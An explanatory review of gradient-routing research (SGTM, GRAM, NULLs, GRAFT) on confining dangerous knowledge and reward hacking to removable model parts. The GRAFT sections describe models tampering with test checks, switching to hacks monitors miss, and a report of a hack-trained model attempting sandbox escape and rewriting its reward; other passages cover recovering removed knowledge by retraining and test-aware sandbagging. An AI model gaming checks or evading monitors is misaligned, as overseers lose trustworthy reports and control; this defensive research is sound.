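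In the two-weight network, suppose routed examples have raised w₂ to 1.5 and left w₁ at 1. The prediction is 2 + 3 = 5, which is correct. If the same example then appears without a label, no mask applies, but the error is zero, so w₁ does not change. Deleting unit 2 lowers the prediction to 2.

Filtering would have discarded the labelled examples, so the unlabelled one would have produced the original error of 2 and changed both weights. In DEMix, the unlabelled example would pass through unit 1 alone, which would predict 2 and learn from an error of 3, regardless of what unit 2 had already learned. Gradient routing can therefore use labels that cover only part of the unwanted data, whereas with filtering the network can learn the rest anywhere.

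Real errors never fall to zero, so absorption can only be partial. This fits the story experiment, where halving the share of labelled stories from 50% to 25% roughly halved ERA's effect. That experiment is the best evidence for absorption in the 2024 paper because it compares routing and filtering with the same labels. The virology result also fits, although the general damage from the deletion makes it harder to interpret. The evidence from "California" is weaker because language models tend to give related words similar output weights anyway, so wherever the researchers had put "California", "Texas" might have ended up near it.

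None of these experiments measured which weights the unlabelled data updated. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measured this for a related method, SGTM, and found that unlabelled data mainly updated the designated weights.

Nardo adds that the designated region must be large enough to hold the unwanted knowledge, since otherwise the network would have to store some of it elsewhere. A reader commenting on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* pointed out that gradients passing back through the designated weights also reach the layers below, which might gradually learn the same material. The reader suggested blocking the gradients at that point. The two-weight network can't show this problem because it has no lower layers.

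### What routing costs

Cloud and colleagues think the most likely reason their approach would fail is that it hurts model performance too much compared with ordinary training. Besides the higher loss on retain stories, they report that the results depended heavily on which tokens they routed, how many neurons they reserved and how strong the masks were. Finding good settings by trial and error might take too much compute for larger models.

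An independent test found a similar loss of performance. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried to confine a language model's verbatim memory of repeated passages to neurons they could delete. They first used masks similar to those of Cloud and colleagues, so that repeated passages updated one group of MLP neurons and all other text updated the rest. Even before they deleted anything, the model predicted new text worse than a normally trained one, apparently because no neurons could learn from all the data. Deleting the memorisation neurons made its predictions worse still, and the damage grew as training went on.

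They call the second problem co-adaptation, meaning that neurons trained on separate data still come to depend on one another. It probably has the same source as absorption. In the two-weight network, w₁ stays at 1 because unit 2 supplies the rest of the answer. That is useful for making the network forget the example, but harmful if unit 2 also helps with examples the network should keep. The large rise in loss on ordinary text in the virology experiment looks like this kind of dependence. The comparison is imperfect because Ghosal and colleagues used stricter masks, whereas ERA lets retain data update every neuron.

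Their solution lets the shared neurons learn from all text and gives each repeated passage some extra neurons that are active only for that passage. They tested it on models of up to 1.7 billion weights. With the extra neurons removed, the model predicted new text as well as an ordinary one and lost more than half of its advantage on memorised passages. DEMix, which also switches each module off for other data, lost little or no performance either. Gururangan and colleagues' largest DEMix models had the same average perplexity as ordinary ones after the same training time, although they had about five times as many weights in total.

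These results suggest a trade-off in choosing when a module is active. A module that takes part in every prediction can absorb unlabelled data, but the rest of the network may come to depend on it. A module that is active only for its own labelled data creates less dependence, but it can't prevent the rest of the network from learning the same material from unlabelled examples. Later methods for removable knowledge, including SGTM and the GRAM design in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), are designed to ease this trade-off while still coping with imperfect labels.

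Routing during pretraining is also a large commitment, because developers have to choose the regions and labels before they train the model. Applying it to a finished model would take far fewer resources. The 2024 team tried several ways of using ERA in fine-tuning to remove knowledge, but none worked. One team member suspected that a model's way of representing concepts is already fixed by then. This doubt concerns knowledge the model has already learned, but fine-tuning can also teach new behaviour. GRAFT, the method in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, routes that behaviour into small added modules while the pretrained weights stay fixed.

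## SGTM and GRAM: confining dangerous knowledge to removable parts

In the 2024 experiments, gradient routing confined knowledge of a subject to part of the model but made the model worse at everything else. Two later methods reduce this damage. Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) trains a model so that developers can later delete its knowledge of one subject. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) give each of several subjects its own module, so one model can serve users with different permissions.

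SGTM and GRAM are meant for dual-use knowledge, such as virology, which helps both vaccine developers and people who want to build a weapon. AI companies already train models to refuse harmful requests, and they use classifiers to screen questions and answers. These measures leave the knowledge in the weights, where a cleverly worded prompt may still reach it. Filtering the training data tries to keep it out altogether. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training, and accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to chance. But filtering withholds the knowledge from everyone, including vetted researchers.

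### What SGTM blocks

Igor Shilov and colleagues, in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a few MLP neurons and one attention head in every layer for the unwanted subject. (An attention head is one of several parallel units that make up an attention module.) The training procedure then depends on the label:

- On text labelled as the unwanted subject, the whole model makes the prediction, but the procedure sets the gradients of all ordinary weights to zero. Only the reserved weights learn.
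- On text confidently labelled as harmless, the procedure switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On all other text, the model trains normally.

After training, developers set the reserved weights to zero for good.

The original method blocked gradients at the neurons' activations instead of at the weights. A small example shows why this matters. A reserved unit in a lower layer multiplies the input, 1, by a weight a = 1. In the layer above, an ordinary unit multiplies that result by b = 2, and a reserved unit multiplies it by 1. The prediction adds up the two units, with a weight c = 1 on the ordinary one and 1 on the reserved one, which gives 2 + 1 = 3. If the correct answer is 4, the three weights have these gradients:

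| Weight | Ordinary training | Original routing | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (reserved, lower layer) | −6 | −2 | −6 |
| b (into the ordinary unit) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| c (out of the ordinary unit) | −4 | −4 | 0 |

Under the original method, *c* still learns from the unwanted text, and *a* receives only a third of its proper gradient. SGTM corrects both problems. In a comparison on Wikipedia, a model trained with the original method had progressed about as far by the end of training as a model trained with a simple filter had a fifth of the way through.

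### Hiding half the Spanish

In the first test, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish, and left a growing share of the Spanish stories unlabelled.

Filtering quickly became less effective when it missed even a few Spanish stories. Whenever some stories lacked labels, SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish than either filtering or the original routing did. It did not remove more than a perfect filter. SGTM also made the model's English worse. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as the filtered model's was 80% of the way through training.

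The researchers measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the model by calculating how much an ordinary model would have to read to do equally well. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM had trained normally on 144 million Spanish tokens. Without its reserved weights, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. For filtering, this percentage is 100% by definition. Among models with 8 to 64 million weights, the larger ones had less leakage.

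The 0.7% is probably too low. Deleting weights can make a model give Spanish words less probability than a model with no knowledge of Spanish would, which raises the loss without removing further knowledge. The researchers corrected for this in most of their tests by fitting one adjustment per vocabulary token after the deletion, but they didn't in this test.

The experiment also gives mixed evidence for absorption. Unlabelled Spanish mainly updated the reserved weights, but the ordinary weights received updates of roughly similar size from both languages, which absorption alone wouldn't predict. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters more than their size, but they leave that for future work.

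### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In the larger test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to give each article a single label, so plenty of biology remained in articles with other labels. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

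The table shows the share of training compute that each method effectively wasted. A figure of 5% means the model did as well as an ordinary one trained with 5% less compute, and a negative figure means it did better than an ordinary one trained with the same compute.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General subjects | Biology tokens needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
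| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

SGTM removed more biology knowledge than the strict filter and kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry. The filtered models did better on general subjects because the training time freed by filtering went to those subjects. The loss in biology was spread over many words, so a handful of suppressed terms can't explain it.

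The last column comes from retraining each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. Undoing RMU, which scrambles a finished model's activations, took only 13 million tokens. Undoing SGTM took two thirds as much text as all the biology in the Wikipedia training set, which was about 137 million tokens.

Part of this resistance could come from the SGTM model being slightly worse overall. To check, the researchers retrained filtered models whose original training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the SGTM model's. In this comparison, the SGTM model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, but it recovered faster at the start. Some of the knowledge had evidently been suppressed rather than removed.

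SGTM works less well for anyone who also wants to serve the biology to trusted users. Even before the deletion, the model was so poor at biology that 85% of the compute was wasted on it, because so few weights could learn from biology articles. Looser masks and more reserved neurons reduced the waste to 30%, and the deletion still removed 88% of the subject. GRAM is built to give trusted users this kind of access.

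### GRAM: a module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues published GRAM in July 2026 in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They did the work mainly at AE Studio, a consulting company that funds its own alignment research, in collaboration with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Every MLP layer in GRAM has a large core and one small module per subject. The layer's output is

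h_out = E_core(h_in) + m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + …,

where each E is an MLP and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text. The core learns from it only some of the time, as do the attention modules and all other shared weights. In the main experiment this was half the time. On general text the core always learns, and in a fifth of the batches a randomly chosen module joins in and learns too. Whoever deploys the model switches off the modules that a given user isn't cleared for.

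Occasionally activating an extra module on general text during training prevents the core from being disrupted when someone later switches a module on. But when a module was active on every general batch, the core came to depend on having one, and general performance dropped once all the modules were off. Ghosal and colleagues found the same co-adaptation in their memorisation experiments.

### Reading the compute ratio

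GRAM's results come as compute ratios. The researchers first train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls. For any other model, they look up the step at which the ordinary model had the same loss:

compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model needed to reach this model's loss) / (steps in the ordinary model's whole run).

Suppose the ordinary model's virology loss after s steps is 8 × s^(−0.1), which gives 3.18 after its full run of 10,000 steps. Suppose also that a GRAM model with the virology module off has a loss of 3.41. The ordinary model reached that loss at step 5,000, halfway through its run, so the compute ratio is 0.5.

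A ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a loss only 7% higher, so it should not be read as half the knowledge being gone. Zero is not a realistic target, because a model that has never seen a virology paper can still predict much of one if it has learned English and some general science. The useful comparison is with a model trained on filtered data.

### Switching off aliens

The researchers first tried GRAM on a model with 26 million weights, using two million synthetic children's stories sorted into 48 topics. Four topics got modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. Given a story in which a boy hears a whirring outside his home, the model wrote about a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

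The GRAM paper compares GRAM with filtering, which needs a separate model for each combination of topics, and with three methods that need less compute. These include DEMix, an older design with one expert per domain and no shared core, and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text.

The third is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to W:

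W′ = W + BA.

In the researchers' model with 800 million weights, W can be a 1,600 by 6,400 matrix, which holds 10.2 million numbers. B is then 1,600 by 128 and A is 128 by 6,400, so together they hold only 1.02 million. For the comparison, the researchers trained a model on general data alone, froze it, and then trained one such adapter for each subject. Removing the adapters restores the original model.

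| Method | Other topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering in every column. Retraining for 75 steps almost completely undid MaxEnt's removal. DEMix did badly throughout because each expert had to learn basic English from its own small share of the stories. The gap between GRAM's kept and removed topics, 0.95 against 0.77, looks modest because children's stories about aliens have a lot in common with other children's stories.

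Letting the core learn from a module's topic makes the full model more capable but the removal less clean. When the core never learned from it, the model scored 0.69 on removed topics and 0.88 on kept ones. When it always did, the scores were 0.89 and 1.04. Increasing the number of topics with modules from 4 to 20 had little effect on the kept topics, though removal got slightly weaker as each topic had less text.

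### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code, each had a module and about 40 million tokens of data. The general data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format, so that a model without virology wouldn't do badly just because it had never seen a paper's layout.

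GRAM and LoRA had results close to those of filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM and LoRA each needed the compute of one run. With its virology module fully on, GRAM had a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology. Turning the module up gradually from 0 to 1 improved virology performance smoothly and did not affect general performance.

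To test whether removed knowledge could be recovered, the researchers retrained each model on about half a million tokens from a removed subject, or 1.3% of the training data on that subject, for up to 200 passes. GRAM, LoRA and filtering resisted this about equally well, while MaxEnt again mostly failed to. The researchers say a better-equipped attacker should expect to recover some of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

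GRAM's close match to filtering on the kept subjects is partly a result of tuning. The researchers sampled text on those subjects three or four times as often as they otherwise would have, and they chose these rates so that GRAM would roughly match filtering.

### Where GRAM and LoRA part

GRAM was better than LoRA in two situations, the first being when several modules were on at once. With all four on, GRAM did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, although training had never activated more than one at a time. LoRA got worse on every subject when the researchers added all four adapters together. If modules can be combined without this loss, one training run yields 16 versions of a model, since each of the four can be on or off. The researchers can't yet explain why GRAM's modules combine better.

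The other was missing labels. The researchers trained models with 400 million weights and hid the labels on half the data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text, while GRAM trained on it with every module on and updated every weight.

| Method, half the labels missing | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.99 | 0.85 |

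This is the strongest evidence so far that routing works better than filtering when labels are incomplete. It is consistent with the Spanish test and the 2024 forest stories, and it comes from real scientific text. But to get good results, the researchers had to shrink each module from 10% of the ordinary MLP's size to 1.25%. They also tested only the version with every module off, so it is unclear how well such small modules would work for a user allowed to have them on.

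In both papers' controlled tests, labels were also missing at random, whereas a real classifier's mistakes follow a pattern. It might miss every paper that describes a dangerous experiment in unusual vocabulary, leaving the module no labelled example of that vocabulary to learn from. The Wikipedia test is somewhat reassuring because it used a real classifier, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* lists errors of this kind as an open question.

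### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

The researchers repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million weights to 5 billion, and kept the data on the four subjects at 1% of the amount of general data. They compared versions with virology on and the other three subjects off. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, all three methods fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed subjects, and retraining restored less of the removed knowledge.

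The suggested explanation is that a small model improves on any subject mostly by getting better at language in general, which it can also learn from other texts. A larger model has already learned the language, so more of its improvement comes from the subject's own texts, and losing them sets it back more.

Several details make the trend less impressive than it looks:

- There was only one training run at each of the two largest sizes.
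- The retraining sample was always half a million tokens. That was over a fifth of each subject's training text at the smallest size and about 0.2% at the largest, so retraining was bound to look weaker in bigger models.
- At 5 billion weights, GRAM's virology came out better than intended. The smaller runs had mixed general-text gradients into the modules' updates, and the researchers had compensated by showing the modules more of their subjects. For the largest run they fixed the mixing but kept the compensation.

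More importantly, the compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, but the harm a model could do depends on its absolute ability. The larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The largest run used about 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest, so even if its ratio on cybersecurity were half as high, the resulting model would be far better at cybersecurity.

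### NULLs: millions of sources instead of a few subjects

A module for each subject works for four subjects or twenty, but not for every book or web page that someone might want removed. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) address that case with a design called NULLs, developed at about the same time as GRAM. NULLs extends their earlier memorisation sinks, the extra neurons that are active only for particular passages.

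Each layer of the Wikipedia model has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons. An article's title determines a fixed, random-looking set of 100 sinks, which are active only when the model reads that article. Two articles share 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks on average, so six million articles can each have their own combination of sinks from the same pool.

NULLs also separates knowledge differently from GRAM, which often stops the core from learning from a restricted subject. In NULLs, the shared neurons learn from everything. A fact that appears in only one article still tends to end up in that article's sinks, because other articles constantly overwrite the shared neurons but rarely change those sinks.

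Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights this way. Switching off an article's sinks removed the facts found only in that article but left those that also appeared in others. A model retrained without the article behaved much the same. Two post-hoc methods destroyed both kinds of fact at similar rates. The model averaged 56.0% on four benchmarks of general ability, against 55.5% for an ordinary model.

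Keeping facts that also appear elsewhere is right for a copyright claim but a drawback for dangerous knowledge, since instructions that appear in ten articles would survive the removal of any one. The answer is to define the source more broadly. In another experiment, the seven Harry Potter books shared one set of sinks. With those sinks turned off, a model retrained on part of the books relearned them no faster than one that had never seen them, while knowledge removed by a post-hoc method returned within 10 steps of retraining. But developers have to choose the sources before training, and the researchers don't know how to handle a removal request that doesn't match them.

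### Is routing better than filtering?

Nardo argued in September 2025 that it is, for three reasons. First, routing can work despite bad labels. Second, it lets one model serve many kinds of user, whereas filtering would need 32,768 training runs to cover every combination of 15 categories of restricted knowledge. Third, developers could turn down the module that holds a model's knowledge of how they test it. If the model then performs differently, it may have been adjusting its performance to the test. Nobody has tried this with GRAM or SGTM.

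Nardo's list of 15 categories includes a model's own values, but deleting what a model knows about its values won't necessarily change how it acts. GRAFT routes behaviour itself, which requires a different kind of label.

The reader who doubted Nardo's first reason gave a 63% chance that a routed network would still learn clearly more of the unwanted material than one trained on filtered data. The later experiments have contradicted this prediction, at least for networks with up to 400 million weights.

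Rathi and Radford (2026) make a better case for filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent was about a 30th. On two sets of medical exam questions, the token-filtered model scored about as well as guessing, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, which counters the worry that a model must understand a danger to avoid it.

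Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work if developers set it to remove anything remotely suspect and then use more compute to make up for the harmless text they lose. This weakens the argument that routing is better because it tolerates labeling errors. SGTM and GRAM were compared with filters that removed whole articles or datasets, and their advantage might be smaller against a token-level filter. A model trained on filtered data still can't give a vetted virologist the missing knowledge without another training run, so control over who can use that knowledge is the more lasting reason to prefer routing.

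### Can a capable model work it out again?

A reader of the forum post by Roland and colleagues asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models can keep learning after deployment and re-derive the knowledge they lack. Someone could paste virology papers into the prompt, or the model could work out the missing steps from general biology.

The reply in the thread was that filtering has the same problem, and that both still help. A company that runs the model on its own computers can watch what users paste in. An attacker also needs time and compute to re-derive the knowledge, which they wouldn't need if the model already had it.

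That is a fair answer for a model behind a company's interface, but a much weaker one for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run unobserved. Yet GRAM has attracted the most interest for open release. According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to the research in July 2026 as a promising way to make such models safer, by deleting the dangerous modules before release. An attacker with the weights could retrain the model for as long as they liked, and the biology knowledge removed with SGTM came back after 92 million tokens of retraining. Removal would make misuse harder but not impossible, and the protection weakens as models get better at reasoning from what remains.

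### Before anyone could use it

The experiments measured only how well models predict text. The SGTM models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the GRAM experiments didn't include such tests either. Models that predict text on a subject poorly are usually less capable in it, but a model that predicts virology papers poorly might still answer a dangerous question correctly.

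None of the GRAM models went through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, either of which could weaken or strengthen the separation. There is some reason to worry that it would weaken, because entanglement returned when Guide Labs instruction-tuned Steerling-8B.

Some knowledge may also be impossible to separate. Even the weak filter, which removed only biology articles, made the Wikipedia model somewhat worse at medicine and chemistry. If advanced virology is mostly ordinary biology applied with skill, no choice of weights or data will remove the virology and keep the biology.

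GRAM hasn't been used in any Claude model, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company is "not sure it ever will be." Using it in production would complicate a training process that is already hard to manage, and developers would have to commit to it before knowing whether the dangerous knowledge would stay separate at that scale.

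## GRAFT: separating reward hacking from wanted behaviour during reinforcement learning

GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning) confines a model's tendency to cheat at graded tasks, whereas SGTM and GRAM confine its knowledge of a subject. Jake Ward, Shawn Hu and colleagues published the method in October 2026 in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Two of them, Alex Cloud and Alexander Turner, had also worked on the original gradient routing paper.

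### Reward hacking and the monitor's blind spot

Reward hacking means scoring highly in training through behaviour the developers did not intend. If a program grades code by running tests, for example, a model may learn to tamper with the tests instead of solving the problem.

Leading companies have this problem in their own training. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, Anthropic rolled back three days of training in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking in Claude Mythos Preview. In April it reviewed its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring programs used to train its models, and found problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of them. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed hacking. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox,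 attack other systems and rewrite its own reward function.

A common remedy is to have a monitor, which can be a program or another language model, read each attempt and flag hacks so that training can subtract a penalty from their reward. This can fail if the monitor misses some kinds of hack. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a hard problem. Two are honest and fail, one is a hack the monitor recognises, and one is a hack of a kind it always misses. Before any penalty, each hack gets a reward of 1 and each failure gets 0. The training method, GRPO, calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own. It also divides by the spread of the rewards, which this example leaves out. The average is 0.5, so each hack has an advantage of 0.5 and becomes more likely.

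A penalty of 2 lowers the flagged hack's reward to −1 and the group's average to 0. The flagged hack's advantage is now −1, but the missed hack's has doubled to +1. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that for this reason a monitor may detect hacking at the start of training but miss it later.

Penalties sometimes work. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that better-designed monitors cut hacking from 70–100% to 0% in medical chat and biography writing, although a 4-billion-weight model could learn to evade even highly accurate monitors on coding tasks. GRAFT is for cases where developers can't build a monitor that prevents hacking, or can't tell whether they have.

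### Two added sets of neurons

GRAFT starts from a trained language model and freezes all its weights. It then adds two equally large groups of neurons, called adapters, to the MLP in every layer. Their outputs are added to the MLP's own, as with GRAM's modules. Developers keep one adapter, the retained one, and later delete the other, the removable one. In the 8-billion-weight model the researchers tested, the two together add only 0.7% to the number of weights. Training then works as follows:

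1. The model attempts tasks with both adapters on, and the monitor checks the attempts.
2. Both adapters learn from unflagged attempts.
3. Only the removable adapter learns from flagged attempts, and its update is twice the usual size.
4. Alongside this, the model practises in an anchor environment, a separate set of tasks that ideally can't be hacked. The removable adapter is off, and only the retained one learns.
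5. After training, developers delete the removable adapter.

The monitor never changes a reward. In the example, the flagged hack still earns 1, so training gives the model no incentive to switch to hacks the monitor misses. The doubling serves the same purpose, because blocking one of two equal adapters halves what the model learns from a flagged hack. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than missed ones, and the monitor would act as a mild penalty.

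However, the retained adapter does learn from missed hacks. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the group's average, so in the example the average is 1/3 and the missed hack has an advantage of 0.67. To keep reward hacking out of the retained adapter, the removable one has to reduce how often missed hacks occur or how much the retained adapter learns from them.

The researchers also tried LoRA adapters, which separated the behaviours less well. Two LoRA adapters add to the same weight matrix, so if each could take any value, they would receive identical gradients from every unflagged attempt and tend to learn the same things. Added neurons have their own input and output weights, so the two groups can develop differently.

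### An arithmetic task that the model could cheat at

The main test used Qwen3-8B and a number puzzle. For example, given 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, the model has to find 44 + 19 + 35. It returns its answer and the program that checks it, and earns the reward if the answer passes, so it can cheat by altering the check or the problem. The monitor caught every case of one kind of cheating and no cases of the others. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples, after which it hacked 4.7% of the time, so that every run would start exploring hacks.

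| Training method | Attempts that hack | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.7% | – |
| Penalty for flagged hacks | about 26% | 3 |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% | 3 |
| GRAFT | 1.6% | 8 |

With no intervention, the model hacked on most attempts, and two of the three runs collapsed. With a penalty of any size, the model stopped using the kind of hack the monitor could detect and learned another kind, so a developer relying on the monitor would have thought it was not hacking. Before deletion, the GRAFT models used the detectable kind on up to 38% of attempts, and the other kinds never became common.

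The researchers measured honest ability on a version of the puzzle that can't be hacked. GRAFT raised the share of puzzles solved by about 16 percentage points according to the paper's main text, but by 19 points, from 60.2% to 79.2%, according to a table in the appendix. The gain can't have come from the anchor environment, a set of programming problems, because training on it alone improved the puzzle score only slightly. Leaving the anchor environment out of GRAFT made no significant difference, with 77.8% solved and 0.4% hacked over three runs.

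GRAFT's lead over other methods depended on the environment. Inoculation prompting tells a model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to learn to misbehave without the instruction, which is then removed. This method did worse than GRAFT when every puzzle could be hacked. When only half could be, it matched GRAFT at both preventing hacking and solving puzzles honestly, perhaps because the other half gave models plenty of practice at honest solving under every method.

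### Six small environments

The researchers also trained SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million weights, on six toy tasks. In one, the model answers simple questions about objects. A correct answer earns 1 point, and on questions about colour, each of four emphatic words earns another 0.1. The monitor detects "actually", "exactly" and "quite", but not "indeed". When the researchers penalised answers the monitor flagged, the model learned to use "indeed", writing for example that a banana is indeed yellow.

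Penalising or discarding flagged attempts left high rates of undetected hacking across the six tasks. GRAFT reduced both kinds of hacking to nearly zero. It also performed better than the starting model on the intended tasks, though the improvement was often smaller than with penalties. GRAFT often reduced hacking considerably even when the monitor flagged only 10% of the hacks it could recognise.

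These tests are a less pure case of routing than the arithmetic one, because the retained adapter was partly trained against the monitor. The researchers couldn't easily design suitable anchor tasks for so weak a model, so they used the same task with the removable adapter off and a penalty for flagged hacks. This anchor training used only 128 attempts per step, compared with 512 for routing. Without any anchor, performance on the intended task fell to almost zero in two environments and below the starting model's in a third.

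When the researchers instead used questions that couldn't be hacked as the anchor, GRAFT eliminated hacking with up to 16 ordinary attempts per anchor attempt. Penalties did not eliminate it in five of the six environments, even when half the attempts came from the anchor. But the anchor questions also taught the intended task, so they may account for the improvement on that task.

GRAFT also failed in two cases. In an addition task with the same four emphatic words, it worked when the monitor recognised only "indeed", but when the monitor recognised only the other three, the final model hacked about 60% of the time. In a sorting task, the researchers removed the wording that told the model when hacking was possible. The model then tried to hack on every question and never produced a sorted list that training could reward, so GRAFT had no honest behaviour to reinforce. A penalty did slightly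 better in this task because it made hacking less rewarding.

### A 32-billion-weight model that learned from recordings

In the largest test, Qwen3-32B learned by imitating recordings of stronger models on multi-step programming tasks, instead of learning from reward. Half of the recordings contained reward hacking. The researchers labelled a random fifth of those hacks and treated everything else as unlabelled, so about 44% of the unlabelled recordings were hacks, and both adapters learned from almost all of them.

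They tested the result on 99 new tasks, with and without an instruction to look for ways to pass without doing the work.

| Model, when told to look for a bypass | Tasks on which it hacked |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-32B | about 30% |
| Trained only on honest recordings | about 30% |
| Two adapters without routing | about 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

GRAFT solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained only on honest recordings. Without the instruction, most methods hacked on fewer than 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training run.

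Deleting the removable adapter leaves the original model plus the retained adapter. The original model hacked on 30% of tasks, so for the rate to fall to zero, the retained adapter must have learned to work against hacking. The result therefore differs from a model that never saw a hack. Perhaps the retained adapter had to counteract the removable one to imitate the honest recordings. This would be a helpful form of the co-adaptation that damaged earlier routed models. The researchers note that ignoring the instruction may not be desirable, since the user had asked for a bypass.

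### Why the missed hacks disappear too

Ward and colleagues propose three ways in which a removable adapter could protect the retained one from hacks that the monitor misses.

The model may stop exploring other hacks because it gains nothing from them once flagged hacks earn the full reward. If three attempts in a group of four are flagged hacks and the fourth is a hack that was missed, the average reward of the unflagged attempts is the missed hack's own reward, so its advantage is zero. This explanation fits the arithmetic test, where other kinds of hacking never took hold. It can't explain the 32-billion-weight test, because the recordings there were fixed.

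Undetected hacks may also affect the retained adapter less once the removable adapter has made hacking likely. When a model gives a choice the probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to that choice's score is 1 − p. If the removable adapter has raised the probability of hacking from 0.1 to 0.9, the gradient shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1, leaving the retained adapter little to learn. Inoculation prompting relies on the same effect.

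Finally, absorption may send more of each update to the removable adapter because that adapter already contains features useful for hacking. The evidence for this is weak. In exploratory tests on the toy tasks, gradient size didn't clearly distinguish the two adapters, although it had in the SGTM experiments. But in the 32-billion-weight test, GRAFT did better than an adapter trained on the labelled hacks beforehand and then frozen, so a fixed inoculation is probably not the whole explanation.

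All three depend on the removable adapter learning something that covers both flagged and missed hacks. If it learns only the flagged trick, the retained adapter can learn the others.

### A general tendency or particular tricks

The researchers moved the trained Qwen3-8B models to two sets of programming problems, which also had checks that could be cheated, to see what the removable adapter had learned from the number puzzles.

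| Model | Hacking on HumanEval | Hacking on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| GRAFT before deletion | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| GRAFT after deletion | 1.2% | 9.9% |

On LeetCode, the models mostly used a kind of hack that the number puzzles don't allow, so the adapter can't have learned that hack from the puzzles. This is the paper's best evidence that the adapter learned a general tendency to hack. But the LeetCode problems used nearly the same format as the puzzles. In four of the five other formats the researchers tried, the adapter raised hacking by no more than about 2 points. Deleting the adapter in those four also lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points, so it held some useful skill as well.

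How far hacking generalises seems to vary between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tentatively suggests that Qwen 3 models, the family GRAFT was tested on, tend not to generalise hacking from one coding problem to another, while GPT-OSS models do so much more readily. A broader tendency to hack might be easier to capture from a few labelled examples, but nobody has tested GRAFT on GPT-OSS.

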